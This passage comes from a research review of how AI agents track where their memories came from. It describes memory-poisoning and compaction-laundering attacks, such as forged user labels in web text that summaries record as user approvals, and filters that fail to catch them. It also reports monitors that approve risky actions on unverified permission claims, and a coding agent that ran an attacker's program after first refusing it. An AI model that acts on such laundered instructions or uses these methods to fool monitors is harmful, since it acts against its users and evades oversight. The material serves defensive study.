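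The network contained 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim and 28 against it. The experiments were much more evenly divided. Four heavily cited papers, all from the same laboratory, reported data supporting the claim, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres. Yet the four favourable papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

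Most of the growth came from papers with no data on the question. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold, but supporting chains grew 777-fold, because each new citation of a review also connected to every chain behind it. Of all chains, 63% passed through one review, and 95% passed through four reviews by the same research group.

The claim also changed as papers repeated it. Some papers had only hypothesized that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears, but later papers cited them as if they had shown it. Three papers cited one study as confirming the main claim, although that study had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Those three citations eventually became part of 7,848 chains of supporting citations.

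Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the claim was true, and a single claim can't show how common the pattern is. But the study shows why a system should not count paths. Anyone who followed the citation chains back to the data would have found four papers from one laboratory. Even that search would have missed most of the contrary evidence, because hardly any chains led to it.

### Common ancestors in an agent's memory

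An agent's derivation graph makes the same search possible for memories. Suppose five notes contain the supplier's account number. The agent follows the arrows back from each note until it reaches items with no parents. If all five notes lead back to the same web page, they count as one source, and the account number keeps the page's trust score of 0.3. Unlike the method of Dong and colleagues, this test doesn't rely on shared errors, so it works for correct numbers and for pages that contain only one fact.

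A test for independence has to trace the source of each claim as well as the source of each item. Two payment notes may both derive from Ana's instruction, while one takes the account number from the register and the other takes it from the bank. Ana's instruction contains nothing about the account number, so the notes can still be independent evidence for it.

Counting original sources can also overstate how many are independent. Suppose the agent reads two pages, combines them in one digest, and writes three notes from the digest. The notes have two original sources, but a digit miscopied in the digest would make all three wrong. A safer count is the largest number of paths from sources to notes that share no item, which here is one. A program can find this number with the maximum-flow calculation that Advogato used, limiting each item to one unit of flow. This count can still be too high,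 because the same language model wrote every note and may have misread two pages in the same way.

The graph can't show copying that happened before the agent stored anything. If five websites took the account number from one false press release, the agent's arrows lead only to five different pages. Dong and colleagues remarked that research on provenance concentrated on managing records that users or applications had already supplied. These websites supplied no such records. The agent could compare the pages for shared errors, but each page may contain only one fact of interest, and the agent doesn't yet know whether that fact is wrong.

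TMA-NM's requirement of two independent trusted parties has the same problem. The register and the bank might both have taken the number from a form that the supplier filled in. If an attacker had altered the form, both would confirm the false number. Someone at the firm could find out where each trusted source gets its data and add those links to the graph by hand, which is realistic for a register and a bank but not for every page the agent reads.

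The safest default for unfamiliar web pages is to treat them all as one source until there is evidence that they are independent. The five pages then leave the account number at 0.3. Ana loses some genuine confirmation, but the first table suggests she loses little, because even a 1% chance of a shared origin would have kept the account number below 0.60.

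## Does rewriting hide where a memory came from?

Five notes can be traced back to one web page only if they still have a record of that page, and rewriting can destroy the record. Laundering occurs when an item passes through a trusted person, tool or summary and loses the record of its untrusted origin, so that it appears trusted. Even an honest person can launder information, as the bookkeeper does by forwarding a stranger's account number.

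### The mark on downloaded files

Ordinary software had this problem before AI agents did. When a browser downloads a file, Windows usually attaches a hidden tag, the Mark of the Web, which records that the file came from the internet. Windows can warn users before they run a marked program, and Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a restricted mode.

Archive programs create new files when they unpack a download, and these files have no mark unless the program copies it from the archive. Versions of 7-Zip before 24.09 did not copy the mark when one archive contained another. Attackers used this flaw, CVE-2025-0411, against organisations in Ukraine before the developer fixed it in November 2024. Windows did not warn the victims when they opened files from strangers.

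An extracted file is a derived item, and copying the mark to it applies the minimum rule. This is easier for 7-Zip than for an agent, because each file comes from a single archive and extraction doesn't change its contents. A language model can combine several sources in one sentence that matches none of them word for word.

### Outside text that becomes the user's history

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* measures how often agents lose the source when they condense what they have read. Each test had two tasks. In the first, the agent read outside material, such as a web page that recommended a procedure, and a language model condensed it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieved that memory and could take a high-risk action that the user had not authorised.

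The researchers reported two rates. The laundering rate is the share of these memories that presented outside content as the user's own history, an established procedure or a confirmation. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carried out the unauthorised action. The table shows both for 96 attacks based on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test MemLineage.

| Model that wrote the memories | Laundering rate | Attack success rate |
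|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 5.2% |

Nearly every condensed memory obscured its source, but most did not lead to the harmful action. When the agent instead stored the outside text unchanged, its origin was still visible, yet every attack succeeded. Condensing the text therefore made these attacks less effective in the next task but much harder to recognise later.

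The low success rates are not very reassuring, because the undefended agent may have made little use of its memories, good or bad. It carried out only one of 24 actions that the user had confirmed with Qwen2.5-14B's memories, and none with Mistral's. In a separate set of 30 invented attacks, between 27% and 100% succeeded, depending on the model.

The laundering rates also depend on the instructions. The researchers asked the models for a helpful memory and did not ask them to keep track of sources.

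### Why text filters failed

The researchers tried two kinds of filter on the stored memories: a prompt filter, which looks for phrases typical of hidden instructions, and a content filter, which looks for risky material such as web addresses and payment terms. The table gives results for memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. The indirect attacks used techniques such as splitting the context or presenting the action as a preference.

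| Defence | Standard attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked (standard / indirect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% | 0% / 0% |
| Prompt filter | 93% | 93% | 0% / 0% |
| Content filter | 20% | 93% | 50% / 0% |
| Firewall | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |

The prompt filter stopped no attacks because the summaries no longer contained the phrases it looked for. The content filter stopped most standard attacks, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions, because legitimate payment notes also mention payments.

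Guessing a memory's source from its text did not work either. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98% of attacks. Writing the source into the memory also failed to stop attacks. With Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the success rate of the standard attacks from 87% to 97%. The agent could read the warning but was free to ignore it.

Filtering the original text before the agent stores it works somewhat better, because any suspicious wording is still there. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors of hidden instructions. PromptArmor, which had the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious warning signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. A false account number on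 a web page looks like an ordinary fact, so the agent that writes M1 has no suspicious wording to notice.

### How the firewall links an action to its sources

The firewall in the table keeps a record of each memory's source that the language model cannot edit. When the agent proposes an action, the firewall does the following:

1. It finds the memories that the agent explicitly cites for the action.
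2. If there are none, it takes the important values from the action, such as an account number or a web address, and looks for memories with the same values in their records.
3. If several memories match, it uses the lowest authority among them. If the match is partial or missing, it uses the lowest authority among all the memories the agent retrieved.
4. It compares that authority with the level the action requires.

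An external source is enough to look something up, but opening a saved workflow requires the user's own history. Payments, emails, deletions and password changes require the user's confirmation, which must cover the same target and kind of action.

In the supplier case, the account number in the proposed payment would match M1 and M2 but not Ana's instruction, so her authority could not support it. This avoids MAP-Graph's weakness of taking the highest trust among the supporting memories.

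None of 629 attacks adapted from recorded AgentDojo runs got past the firewall, and it allowed all 97 confirmed actions. The true success rate for attacks like these is probably below about 0.5%. But as with TMA-NM, the result assumes that the records are correct. When the researchers deleted the source from 20% of records, still no attack succeeded, but the firewall allowed only 81% of confirmed actions. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. When they mislabelled 10% of risky actions as read-only, about 11% did.

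The firewall also depends on the agent retrieving the right memory. With 20 irrelevant memories in the store, the firewall allowed 79% of confirmed actions when the agent retrieved ten memories, and 99% when it retrieved 20. For most of the wrongly blocked actions, the agent had not retrieved the confirmation.

### Forged speakers in coding agents

Coding agents also replace long conversations with summaries, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares how nine coding agents pass the conversation to the model that writes the summary.

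Five of the agents first combine the conversation into one text, with a label before each message showing who or what produced it. They do not check whether a web page or file contains the same label. An attacker can therefore publish a line that looks as if the user typed it, and an accurate summary will list it among the user's instructions. The other four agents keep each message's speaker in a separate data field, which the text of a web page cannot change.

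Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in all nine agents, running each one's summary prompt five times on each of three language models.

| How the agent passes on the conversation | Agents | False approval recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened into text | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 for each |
| Flattened into text | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| Flattened into text | Cline | 13 of 15 |
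| Speakers kept as data | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 for each |

A language model judged the summaries, and a model from another family agreed with it on all 18 it checked. The last four agents' summaries often kept the planted words too, but presented them as a claim from a document.

Further tests point to the label as the cause. In one comparison, pi recorded 87% of false approvals as the user's when they had a forged label, and 6% when the same words had no label. In tests at seven conversation lengths, from about 2,800 tokens (pieces of words) to about 908,000, pi recorded the approval as the user's every time. Compacting the conversation five times in a row did not remove the approval.

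The exact rate varies between experiments. In a larger set of tests, with 72 runs on each of three companies' models, pi's rate was 67 to 69%, well below the 100% in the table.

### From a false approval to a harmful action

Dabirsiaghi then tested whether agents would act on the false approval, which was for running a program from the attacker's server. In a sealed test environment, an agent working from pi's summary ran the program in all five runs when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, and in two of five when it was about 263,000. The counts were the same when the user had genuinely approved the program. The agent was therefore more cautious about running such a program at all in long conversations, not better at spotting forgeries.

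The summaries of the other four flattening agents also led to the program running, in four of five runs for OpenHands and one of five for each of the other three. The program never ran in the comparison runs without a planted approval.

These staged tests used a simple agent that received the finished summary. Dabirsiaghi also ran the real pi program from start to finish with a scripted user. At first, the agent inspected the attacker's program and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the attacker's program in three of six sessions with the forged line and in none of five without it. A sixth session without the forged line could not test the effect because the agent ran the attacker's program before compaction.

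With only eleven sessions, all three of those runs would have fallen among the six with the forged line about 12% of the time even if the line had no effect. The user's next message also mattered. The agent never ran the program after a bare acknowledgement, but a mildly urgent message led it to do so both with and without the forged line. In the reported sessions, the user asked a neutral question about what came next.

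In one of the successful attacks, the summary preserved the agent's concerns about the program but added that the user had now approved it. A clear record of the agent's refusal offered much better protection. In 50 staged runs with such a record, the program ran only once, even though most of the runs also contained forged approvals or forged evidence that the program was safe. The model writing the summary could check a claimed safety check against the tool results, but it had nothing to check a claimed approval against.

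False restrictions can also do harm. When Dabirsiaghi planted an instruction not to edit certain files, the agent's plan avoided them 92% of the time, compared with 98% for a genuine instruction and 6% with no instruction. An attacker could use such an instruction to keep a code-reviewing agent away from a file with a hidden flaw.

The results probably overstate the danger from openly harmful programs. The test program was harmless, and a program designed to steal passwords never ran in the live tests, even when the summary recorded an approval for it.

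### Checking the summary against the user's real words

Dabirsiaghi proposes checking the summary against the original conversation, which the software still has when the summary arrives. The software compares each claim that the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages and with the outside text. If a claim resembles the outside text more closely than the user's messages, the software relabels it as having no known source.

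At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of laundered claims and wrongly relabelled 2% of 324 legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly relabelled 9%. Requiring the user's exact words would be impractical because summaries paraphrase, and doing so relabelled at least 72% of the legitimate claims.

The legitimate claims came from only four conversations, and the test attacks were not designed to evade the check. An attacker who imitated the user's wording would probably evade it more often.

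Changing how the software prepares the conversation is simpler. The software could alter any speaker label in outside text so that the label no longer works. Judging by the comparison without forged labels, this might reduce pi's laundering rate to around 6%. Keeping the speakers as data stopped the attack completely in the tests.

### Warnings that disappear without an attacker

Summaries can also leave out that nobody has checked a claim. Hu studied this in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), using systems where one language model, the monitor, approves or refuses actions that another agent proposes. The main test used 40 actions that were acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor access to company data. A note claimed that the action was authorised, and Hu varied whether the note included a warning that the claim was unverified. The table shows how often five of the eleven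 monitors approved the actions.

| Monitor | No claim of permission | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no marking | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The warning made a large difference for most of these monitors. Without it, they treated the claim almost as if someone had verified it. But Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly everything once a note claimed permission, with or without the warning.

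Hu then tested how often ordinary software drops the warning. General summaries lost it in 10 to 13% of cases. Models that compressed notes to store in memory lost it in 36 to 90%, depending on the model. Two language models judged these outputs and mostly agreed with each other. No attacker was involved, and the loss came from making the notes shorter.

When a note passed through both a summary and memory compression, three monitors' approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%. But the warning had also made the monitors refuse 47 to 100% of safe requests, and they refused none after compression. Keeping the warning would therefore not be enough to make the monitors tell safe requests from risky ones.

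Even when Hu used a summarizing model that kept some form of the warning 98% of the time, two monitors approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the permission as a fact and moved the warning to the end, where it no longer clearly applied to that claim. Instructing monitors to reject unverified permission worked for some, but it also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many legitimate requests.

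The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of this problem. Information that is harmless when an agent first stores it can become unsafe when the agent reuses it with more authority. The agent may treat an observation as evidence, then as an instruction, and finally as a rule about which tools to use. The survey therefore separates permission to store information from permission to let it influence an action.

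### Is the model or the surrounding code at fault?

Dabirsiaghi argues that researchers have wrongly blamed language models for confusing sources. In the five flattening agents, the software removes the reliable record of who said what before the model sees the conversation. A forged line can then be identical to a genuine one, so even a perfect model could not always tell them apart. The sharp difference between the two groups of agents strongly supports this argument in the case of forged speakers.

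Confusion about sources, a weakness of the model, is one of nine weaknesses that Dash and colleagues list. Two others are in the instructions and five are in the design of the software. Their tests of two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes) on the same language model (GPT-OSS-120B) also show how much the software matters.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that planted a harmful memory | 34% | 67% |
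| Planted memories that affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Plausible false facts that entered memory | 8% | 65% |

Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw has to search for a memory before using it. So the two agents' exposure differed greatly even though they used the same model.

The plausible false facts are harder to explain with Dabirsiaghi's account, because they needed no forged speaker. The supplier's web page gives a false account number in text that isn't made to look like Ana's, and the agent classes the number as worth storing. Keeping speakers as data would help the agent record the source correctly, but would not stop it from storing the number.

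Hu's results suggest that more of the problem lies with the models. Models given the same notes kept the warning at very different rates, and monitors given the same warning reacted in opposite ways. Models also differed in another of Dabirsiaghi's tests, where an instruction to ignore commands in the conversation reduced laundering from 86% to 60% with a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, but only from 53% to 46% with one from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the attacker's conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, while the OpenAI and Zhipu models never refused.

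Of these types of laundering, forged speakers come mainly from faults in the code, while lost warnings come mainly from how models rewrite and read text. Software can address both in a similar way, by storing the source and verification status where the model cannot rewrite them. A better model would lose fewer warnings, but it could not recover a source that the software had already deleted.

### Messages from other agents

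Suppose Ana's firm uses a second agent to research suppliers, and that agent tells the payment agent that the account is authorised. If the payment agent trusts other agents more than web pages, an attacker only has to mislead the research agent. Hu credits Romanchuk and Bondar with formalising this problem as semantic laundering, in which a poorly supported claim becomes acceptable once it passes through a trusted agent's interface.

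Hu's experiment provides some evidence because the unverified claims came from a planning agent. The planner's claim raised Qwen2.5-3B's approval of risky actions from 4% to 99% despite the warning. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same claim and warning lowered approval from 24% to 5%. Naming the source was also much less effective than an explicit warning in a separate test, where Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions when the note described the permission as reported by the requester and 16% when it described it as unverified.

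Hu never attributed the same claim to a web page, so the result doesn't show that agents trust other agents more than outside text. The effect may come from the claim of permission rather than from the speaker. On a separate benchmark, a claim that a supervisor had given permission raised the average approval of unsafe actions from 53% to 74%.

Software can treat another agent's message like a tool's output, so that the model doesn't have to make this judgement. The memory firewall gives a tool's output the lowest authority of anything the tool used. Under the same rule, the research agent's message would have no more authority than the web page the agent had read. The firewall's tests did not fully cover transfers of authority between agents, so it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

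### Memory poisoning outside research

Companies have already tried to plant memories in people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites had hidden instructions in buttons that offer an AI summary. When a user clicks the button, their assistant receives the company's request for a summary, along with instructions to remember the company as a trustworthy source or recommend it to the user.

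Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, as well as free tools for making them. These figures count attempts and do not show how many assistants stored the instructions. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* explains that a stored instruction can affect later conversations on other subjects, including health and finance.

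There is less evidence of more serious attacks. Dash and colleagues also mention cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but they cite reports by security researchers, which do not alone show that criminals have used the method. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions people misleading Meta's customer support agents, though not necessarily through stored memories. It also criticises many earlier experiments for assuming that attackers can reach the memory store directly or use the victim's account. Dabirsiaghi's attack needs neither kind of access, but he carried it out only in sealed test environments and reported the flaw to the developers of all five affected agents.

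The summary buttons also show a weakness in defences that label information by how it arrives. If Ana clicked one on a supplier's website, the company's words would reach her assistant as her own message. TMA-NM gives the user's messages the authority to support actions, so it could treat the company's instruction as Ana's. To prevent this, the software would have to record that the text came from a link, even though Ana sent it.

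## How much useful memory does the minimum rule cost?

Under the minimum rule, a single untrusted ancestor makes an item untrusted. Agents keep writing new items from old ones, so eventually almost everything in memory may descend from something untrusted. Security researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 paper by Andrei Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers for the idea, but a 1977 MITRE report had already described the same problem.

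### How quickly labels creep

Suppose 5% of the first generation of items, such as messages and web pages, are untrusted. The agent writes each new item from five stored ones, picked independently. A new item is trusted only if all five are, so the probability that it is trusted is 0.95⁵ = 0.774, and 22.6% of new items are untrusted. If the agent writes another generation from these items in the same way, the probability falls to 0.774⁵ = 0.277, and 72.3% are untrusted.

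| Untrusted at the start | Inputs per new item | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 22.6% | 72.3% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 5 | 4.9% | 22.2% | 71.5% |
| 5% | 2 | 9.8% | 18.5% | 33.7% |

Stricter control over what enters memory doesn't help for long. Cutting the untrusted share from 5% to 1% delays the spread of low trust by only about one derivation step. Deriving each memory from fewer inputs helps more.

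Real memories probably mix less thoroughly than this. Notes about a supplier draw mostly on other notes about the same supplier, so untrusted material tends to stay together. If each memory's five inputs all came from one topic, and 5% of topics were untrusted throughout, the untrusted share would stay at 5%. But a weekly digest draws on every topic, so it would be labeled untrusted, and any later note that uses it would inherit that label.

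Gregory and colleagues simulated creep in teams of agents that pass work to one another. Their labels marked secrets instead of untrusted data, but the mathematics is the same. An agent that handled anything sensitive kept the sensitive label from then on, and the researchers measured the share of tool calls that either introduced sensitive data or took place under that label. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending messages through one central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with the best possible layout. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents lowered the share.

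Ana's firm could similarly have one agent read the web and another make payments. But even the best layout did not prevent creep, and adding agents creates more links to monitor. If every agent can message every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. The simulation used no language model, and a tool call under a sensitive label is only a rough stand-in for lost work.

### Tasks completed with and without label checks

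Most tests with real models use *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of agent on it, including one with no label checks and one that labelled its whole context and could not take most consequential actions after reading anything untrusted.

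The third, Fides, replaces untrusted values with placeholders, which the model that plans the task can pass to tools without reading the values. If the task needs a summary of untrusted text, a second model with no access to tools writes it and puts it behind another placeholder. The planning model can open a placeholder, but doing so makes the planning model's context untrusted.

| Tasks completed, with no attacks | No checks | Whole context labelled | Fides |
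|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack, GPT-4o | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Average of the four, o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Labelling the whole context roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Travel was the exception because many of its tools are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks.

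Fides recovered some of the loss. Its remaining gap came partly from the model's trouble with placeholders and partly from the checks. With GPT-4o, the gap was 34 points. Fides completed 60.6% of tasks when the checks were switched off, so about 24 of those points came from placeholders and about 11 from the checks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled placeholders much better. Its gap was 23 points, of which about 6 came from placeholders and 17 from the checks. Better models can therefore reduce the loss from placeholders without removing the loss from the checks.

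Some of the second loss is justified, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and an attacker could have changed the file. In tests with attacks, the unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. With the checks on, no attack that the rules were meant to stop succeeded.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, fixes more of the plan in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how one model writes the plan as a Python program and a second, isolated model processes untrusted data. The software tracks which data each value depends on and checks the rules before each tool call.

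*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo comparatively modest. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), which presents a rival system, found that CaMeL did worse than an unprotected agent on the same benchmark. It also cites a 0% result on another benchmark, AgentDyn, and suggests that CaMeL cannot handle tasks that develop beyond the first prompt. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in task completion for systems like Fides and CaMeL at up to 30%.

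The Fides results probably understate how much usefulness the agent would lose by protecting Ana's payment. In those tests, the payment tool required a trusted context for the decision to pay, but it did not check where the account number came from. The agent could have paid the account listed on the web page as long as the planning model never read the number.

*SPA* tested stricter label checks on an agent that plans before it reads outside data. The checks also covered the values the agent passed to tools. With them, task completion on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of attempts, typically because the agent had tried to use an untrusted tool result in a more sensitive tool. Of 949 attacks, they prevented four that would otherwise have succeeded, all in banking. Planning first had already stopped nearly all the others.

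### Counting approvals as well as failures

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to label checks. The unprotected agent acts without asking the user, but real products often ask before any consequential action. An agent that can use labels to show that an action is safe doesn't have to ask. They therefore measured how many tasks each agent completed without approvals, and how many approvals it needed in total.

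They also built Prudentia, a successor to Fides that gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so the model can avoid plans that would break them. The table shows the results with GPT-5, and the last column counts approvals across all the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Completed without approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
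| Whole context labelled | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Even the crudest labels saved work compared with an agent that always asks, and Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as that agent. But the results depended on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, while Fides completed 50.3%. Prudentia also cost more to run. An average banking task with GPT-4o cost about 3.9 cents, compared with 0.4 cents for the agent that labelled its whole context.

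Prudentia saves some approvals by asking the user to endorse a whole text. If an email lists ten jobs, Ana can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Her approval would also cover anything an attacker had hidden in the email, so it is much broader than TMA-NM's approval of a single payment. Kolluri and colleagues used the same rules as the Fides tests, so the origin of an account number still did not matter.

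How much the rule limits an agent also depends on whether the agent must read untrusted text to decide what to do. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks as requiring this. On WASP, a benchmark where agents comment or vote on websites, the agent could find the right button without reading other users' posts. Prudentia needed no approvals there, blocked every attack, and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent with all four models tested.

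These figures measure lost work within tasks, so they don't show how much memory would remain usable after months of rewriting. There are three main ways to reduce that loss.

### Labelling claims instead of whole items

If the system labels each claim in M2 separately, the payment schedule keeps Ana's 1.0 and the account number stays at 0.3. The agent can then use the schedule to remind Ana that a payment is due, but it still can't use the account number to pay.

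This also slows label creep, because an item may draw on five others while each of its claims rests on only two. In the earlier example, the untrusted share after two steps would then be 18.5% instead of 72.3%.

Fides already does something similar with structured data. It can label the amount and date of a bank transaction as trusted and the description as untrusted, because the bank sets the amount and date and the other party writes the description. The fields are separate before the language model sees them, so the software can match each label to its value.

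Dividing a sentence that a language model wrote is much harder, because any word in it may depend on anything in the model's context. If the agent writes M2 with Ana's instruction and the web page in its context, the page could lead it to write "weekly" instead of "monthly". A label that credits the schedule to Ana would then be wrong.

The safest solution is to keep the model from mixing the sources. The software could store M2 as a form, with one field for the schedule and another for the account number. A model that sees only Ana's message fills in the first field, and the software copies M1's number into the second. This works well for payments, but less well for a summary of a long negotiation, where the useful part may be how several people's statements relate to each other.

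Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which inputs influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from only those inputs. The new answer cannot copy anything from the omitted inputs, but the omitted inputs may have affected which ones the method kept.

The agent itself connected the schedule to the account number, so that connection needs a third label. A payment depends on all three claims, so its trust is still at most 0.3.

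### Sources that would each have been enough

The minimum rule treats every parent as necessary. This is right for Ana's instruction and an account number, since the agent needs both to pay. But if the web page and the register give the same number, either one would have been enough, so the rule is wrong to treat both as necessary.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives a precise way to record whether a result needs two database rows together or could come from either one alone. Each row gets a symbol, and the expression for the result multiplies the two symbols if both rows are needed and adds them if either is enough.

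A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic, but it need not have subtraction or division. The same expression can therefore represent different information in different semirings. With ordinary numbers, it can count the ways to derive a result. With trust scores, the maximum can replace addition and the minimum can replace multiplication.

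Let a be Ana's instruction, w the web page and r the register. A payment needs the instruction and an account number from either source:

a × (w + r) = min(1.0, max(0.3, 0.9)) = 0.9

Multiplying out the brackets gives (a × w) + (a × r), or max(0.3, 0.9), which is also 0.9. The order in which the system combines the sources therefore doesn't change the trust. If the agent had found the number only on the web page, the trust would be a × w, or 0.3. A second web page with a score of 0.3 would not raise it. This method therefore avoids counting copied sources twice, but genuine corroboration doesn't raise the trust either.

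Alternative derivations can reduce label creep considerably. In the first example, 22.6% of new items were untrusted after one step. If every item had two independent derivations, each sufficient on its own, both would be untrusted only 0.226² = 5.1% of the time.

The method assumes that the system can tell whether sources are alternatives or are all required. A database query states this explicitly, but a log of an agent's work usually shows only that the instruction, the page and the register were all in the model's context. Wang and colleagues, in their provenance survey, treat such a link as a candidate, meaning that the source may have contributed content but nobody has established that it supports the claim.

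The agent can test for an alternative by writing M3, which draws only on Ana's instruction and the register. If M3's account number exactly matches the one in M2, the system can record the register as an alternative. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, reaching 31 with five sources, but a firm could test only its most trusted sources.

Taking the maximum also makes a claim as trusted as its most trusted source, so an attacker would only need to change the register. A firm could require two trusted sources for payments, as TMA-NM does for numbers from untrusted memories, and use the maximum for less risky actions.

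### Informing answers without authorising actions

The third remedy keeps the label but limits what it prevents. M2 can help the agent answer a question but can't justify a payment. MAP-Graph does this with separate thresholds for answers and actions, and TMA-NM and MemLineage do it with gates. Even if 72% of memories were untrusted, the agent could still use all of them to answer questions.

A system can make finer distinctions between actions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) pass two labels along the derivation links, one for untrusted data and one for secrets. One of their rules blocks an outgoing message only if its ancestors include both untrusted data and secrets. An agent can then send a customer a summary of a public web page, which a rule against all untrusted ancestors would forbid. They report that their system matched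 the security of ordinary information-flow control on AgentDojo while completing substantially more tasks. A payment would still need a stricter rule, because a false account number does harm without revealing any secret.

This remedy assumes that reading an untrusted memory does not affect the agent's later actions. If Ana asks where the account number came from and then tells the agent to email a customer, the web page's text may still be in the model's context when it writes the email. The system can avoid this by answering the question in a separate context or by taking the consequential actions first. In one AgentDojo task, Prudentia had to list the day's appointments and find a password-reset link. It opened the untrusted text without asking for approval because it planned no consequential action afterwards.

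Fides also lets untrusted text influence a decision in a limited way. The isolated model can reduce the text to a yes or no, which has no room for an attacker's instructions. In one example, the agent books a hotel only if its reviews give it a rating above 4. A false "yes" can still cause a wrong booking, and if the question is whether an account belongs to the supplier, it could cost Ana a payment.

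The remedy also depends on answers being harmless. In tests by Costa and colleagues, one attack was an instruction to the agent to recommend a particular place to the user. Fides did not stop it, because it changed only the text of the answer. Costa and colleagues point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, so the software could display the label or block the text.

A false answer could harm Ana as much as a wrong action. If she asks for the supplier's account number, the agent may give her the one from M2. She could then enter it at the bank herself or paste it into a new instruction to the agent. If she pastes it, the agent could trust the number as if it came from her, as could happen with text from a summary button. The agent should therefore show where the number came from each time it gives it to her, and the software should check whether a number in her instructions matches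 one from an untrusted memory.

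## Is it enough to check the items a graph memory retrieves?

MAP-Graph, TMA-NM and the memory firewall all check whether an agent may rely on a particular memory, but not why the agent retrieved that memory instead of another. Suppose the agent looks for the supplier's account number and instead retrieves Ana's own record of a courier's account. The record is genuine, so it will pass a check on its origin, and the money will go to the wrong company. In a graph memory, an attacker may be able to cause this without changing any record.

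### How a random walk chooses what to recall

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes HippoRAG 2, a memory that connects facts from different documents. A language model reads each stored passage and extracts triples, such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello). The names or phrases at the two ends of each triple become nodes, and so does each passage. Links connect names or phrases that share a triple or have similar meanings, and connect each passage to the names and phrases it contains.

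The system finds the five triples closest in meaning to the question, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The names in the remaining triples are the main starting points for a random walk like EigenTrust's, except that the weights measure relevance instead of trust. Every passage also gets a small starting weight based on its similarity to the question. The passages with the highest final weights go to the model that writes the answer. If no triple is relevant, the system skips the walk and ranks passages by similarity alone.

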